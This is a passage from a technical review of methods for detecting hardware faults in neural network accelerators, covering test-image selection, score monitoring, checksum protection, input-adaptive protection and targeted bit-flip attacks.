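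If each fault changed 5% of the answers, ten random images should expose about 40% of the faults (1 − 0.95¹⁰). But the network misclassifies about 2.6% of images even without faults. If the 5% includes these mistakes, each fault adds only about 2.4 percentage points, and the formula gives 22%, which is close to the reported figure.

Another method in the same paper picks images that resemble several classes, and it needed between 14 and 109 images to reach full coverage. Neither result is strong evidence about mild faults, because the faults tested already did noticeable damage. The review also leaves open whether the approach works with many more images and classes. Bellarmino and colleagues needed more than half of their test set to find every critical fault in MobileNetV2, which is another reason for caution.

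### How to rank the images

In *A Self-Test Framework for Detecting Fault-induced Accuracy Drop in Neural Network Accelerators*, Meng, Hosseini and Yang (2021) designed a self-test that regularly runs 5 to 20 images and reports a fault if any of them changes class. To choose the images, they simulated 1,680 sets of faults and measured the share of sets that changed each image's class. This share is the input's vulnerability, except that each set contains many faults. The sets covered random bit flips, flips of top bits only, and weights that drift from their correct values. They preferred images that were vulnerable to all three.

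When they tested VGG-16 with new sets of faults, about 5% of the damaged networks passed the smallest test and about 2% passed the largest. They recommend testing with 15 images. However, even their lowest fault rate, 0.01% of all bits, means about 12,000 flipped bits in an 8-bit VGG-16 with 15 million weights, and a single stuck bit is much harder to find.

Simulating so many faults takes a lot of computing. In *Exploring Image Selection for Self-Testing in Neural Network Accelerators*, Meng and Yang therefore compared five rules that rank images without fault injection. They tested the rules on 8-bit versions of VGG-16 and ResNet-20, trained on CIFAR-10. Most rules selected 20 images. The table shows the share of damaged networks that each selection exposed when 0.05% or 1% of all weight bits were flipped at random.

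| Selection rule | VGG-16, 0.05% | VGG-16, 1% | ResNet-20, 0.05% | ResNet-20, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest margin | 30% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Lowest probability of the winning class | 45% | 100% | 85% | 100% |
| Largest expected effect of a bit flip | 22.5% | 77.5% | 15% | 100% |
| Margin and expected effect combined | 47.5% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Every neuron active at least once | 0% | 22.5% | 0% | 25% |
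| Earlier fault injection (2021 method) | 0% | 7.5% | 0% | 17.5% |

Activating every neuron exposed few faults, because errors often disappear later in the computation or are too small to change the class. Meng and Yang recommend using the probability of the winning class to predict vulnerability, because it takes little computation and does well overall. For single bit flips, Mahmoud and colleagues had found that the margin, the winning class's lead over the runner-up, was the better predictor. The amount of damage may explain the difference. One small error mostly matters if it erases the margin, whereas thousands of flipped bits can raise the score of any class, so images for which many classes score close to the winner become the most vulnerable.

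The last row is the most surprising, because images chosen by the 2021 method had exposed almost all damaged networks in the original study. Meng and Yang explain that the software in the original study converts weights to 8 bits differently. The two versions of VGG-16 must also have different weights, since their accuracy was 99.32% in the first study and 90.87% in the second. An image whose top two classes score almost equally in one network can have a clear winner in another. Anyone who retrains a network or changes its number format should therefore choose new test images.

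### Watching the scores or the class

A test can also look for changes in the scores. In *Monitoring the Health of Emerging Neural Network Accelerators with Cost-effective Concurrent Test*, Liu, Liu and colleagues studied chips that store each weight as a memory cell's electrical resistance, which can drift. They selected 50 images whose scores were nearly equal for all classes and ran them on damaged copies of two classifiers. Changes in the top class revealed 56.8% of the damaged digit classifiers and 67.2% of the damaged photograph classifiers. Checking instead for a shift of more than 5% in the top score revealed all of them.

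Moussa, Hefenbrock and Tahoori object in *Compact Test Pattern Generation For Multiple Faults In Deep Neural Networks* that the scores are often inaccessible, for example when the network is a trade secret, and that they fluctuate even on healthy hardware. They add that users can safely ignore faults that change no class, but this argument is weak when harm depends on the input. A fault that shifts the scores of 50 test images without changing their classes may still change the class of another image with a smaller margin. However, a test based on scores also reacts to nearly harmless damage. The mildest drift in Liu and colleagues' experiment lowered the digit classifier's accuracy only from 99.04% to 99.01%.

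Moussa and colleagues therefore search for artificial inputs that change class under many faults. They start with a list of 50 to 200 damaged versions of a network. For an input x and a fault f, they measure the difference

o(x, f) = Σ (fault-free probability of class − faulty probability of class)²

where the sum runs over all classes. They then look for the input whose smallest difference across the whole list is as large as possible. If they maximised the average instead, a few severe faults could dominate the result while the input missed the others. They cross off every fault that changes the class of this input and repeat the search for the rest.

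Between 2 and 31 inputs were enough to expose the faults on each list. The same inputs also exposed 97.8% to 99.9% of 1,000 faults that were not on the list. The faults were severe, though, inverting at least half of the bits in 5% or 10% of the weights. Ordinary images might expose many of them too, and the paper doesn't compare its inputs with random ones. A list of single-bit faults would better test whether the method finds mild, input-dependent faults.

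Ahmed and Tahoori (2023), in *One-Shot Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks Based on Distribution Shift Detection*, test a network with a single input by checking whether the distribution of its outputs has shifted. They report up to 24% better coverage than existing methods, with 10,000 times fewer test inputs. One input can be enough because the check uses all the outputs, while the class alone shows only whether the prediction changed.

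### Checks that do not rely on test images

*Special Session* describes a way to test the circuit directly. A program derives test patterns from the circuit diagram, and these identify faulty multiply-and-add units, whose positions the chip records. The chip then switches off units with faults in the high bits, which can cause large errors, but it can keep using a limited number of units with faults in the low bits. The test result doesn't depend on which images the chip processes, but the chip may switch off units whose faults would never have changed a class. A fault that appears after one test also remains unnoticed until the next.

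A chip can instead check each calculation as it happens. One method, algorithm-based fault tolerance, adds a checksum to every matrix multiplication. In the small network, the weights on x₁ and x₂ are 3 and 1 for score A and −2 and 4 for score B. Adding the two weights on each input gives 1 for x₁ and 5 for x₂, so the two weighted sums, before the biases and ReLU, must add up to x₁ + 5x₂. The next table shows what happens after the weight 3 changes to 7.

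| Input | Expected total | Total with the fault | Alarm | Class changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 3) | 15 | 15 | no | no |
| (3, 4) | 23 | 35 | yes | yes |
| (2, 6) | 32 | 40 | yes | no |

The checksum detects errors in the current calculation, so it raises no alarm for (0, 3), where the wrong weight multiplies a zero. It does raise one for (2, 6), even though B wins with or without the error. Running two chips side by side and comparing their answers avoids such alarms but, according to Murphy's review, doubles the hardware cost and drains a car's battery faster.

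### Stronger protection for vulnerable inputs

Fully protecting every image wastes effort if most would keep their class without it, so Xue and colleagues adapted the protection to the input. For a classifier, accuracy on a single input is the share of runs that give the right class. In their tests with random bit flips, this accuracy changed by up to 80% for some inputs and by less than 5% for many others.

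The team called the sensitive inputs complex and the others simple. They then trained a small machine-learning model to predict which kind a new input is. Complex inputs get strict protection and simple ones get more lenient protection. This saved an average of 46.9% of the computation spent on protection, compared with equally strict checksums for every input. When the team also gave sensitive layers more protection than robust ones, the saving rose to 53.88%. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform protection, although it fell in some tests with many faults.

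These percentages refer only to the overhead of protection. If the checksums add 10% to a chip's work, cutting that added work by 46.9% reduces the total by only about 4%.

If the predictor labels a simple input as complex, the chip does some unnecessary work, but if it labels a complex input as simple, the chip weakens the protection where a bit flip is most likely to change the answer. Xue and colleagues therefore concentrated on recognising complex inputs correctly.

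They also count inputs that always fail as simple. This saves computation, because protection against faults cannot correct an answer that is wrong even without a fault. But a fault can replace one wrong answer with a worse one. Laskar and colleagues found that class changes caused by faults were more often safety-critical than a network's ordinary mistakes, so weaker protection for these inputs is a risk in a car.

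The method suits temporary bit flips better than permanent faults. A particular stuck bit can still cause errors on an input that is simple on average over many random faults, as with some of the easier digits in Bellarmino and colleagues' experiments.

In a later version of the paper, a graph neural network, which processes data represented as connected points, predicts how vulnerable the input and the parts of the network being protected are. It identifies critical inputs and components with more than 95% accuracy. Its average saving of 42.12% cannot be compared with the earlier 46.9%, because the new baseline already protects only the most fragile parts. It also needs separate training data for each network it assesses. Generating these data took about two minutes for AlexNet with a small set of aerial photographs and about six hours for a large image classifier with ImageNet.

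### Faults aimed at particular inputs

All these tests assume that faults occur independently of the test. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks* (Khalid, Hanif and Shafique, 2021) distinguishes attackers who want as many wrong answers as possible from those who want one particular misclassification. The second kind of attacker can choose a fault because it affects only selected inputs, as the low-impact flips in *Terminal Brain Damage* show. Accuracy then barely changes, so a good result on a test set is weak evidence that nobody has tampered with the chip.

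Selected test images offer little more assurance. Meng and Yang flipped the top bits of randomly chosen weights, and their images with the smallest margins exposed at least 95% of the altered networks. These flips represent an attacker who wants to cause maximum damage, so the result doesn't show that the images would expose one who wants to remain unnoticed.

Comparing the stored weights and instructions with cryptographic checksums from a trusted copy is a better test of integrity, because the result doesn't depend on the image. It cannot detect changes to the arithmetic circuits, so those require checks on the calculations themselves.
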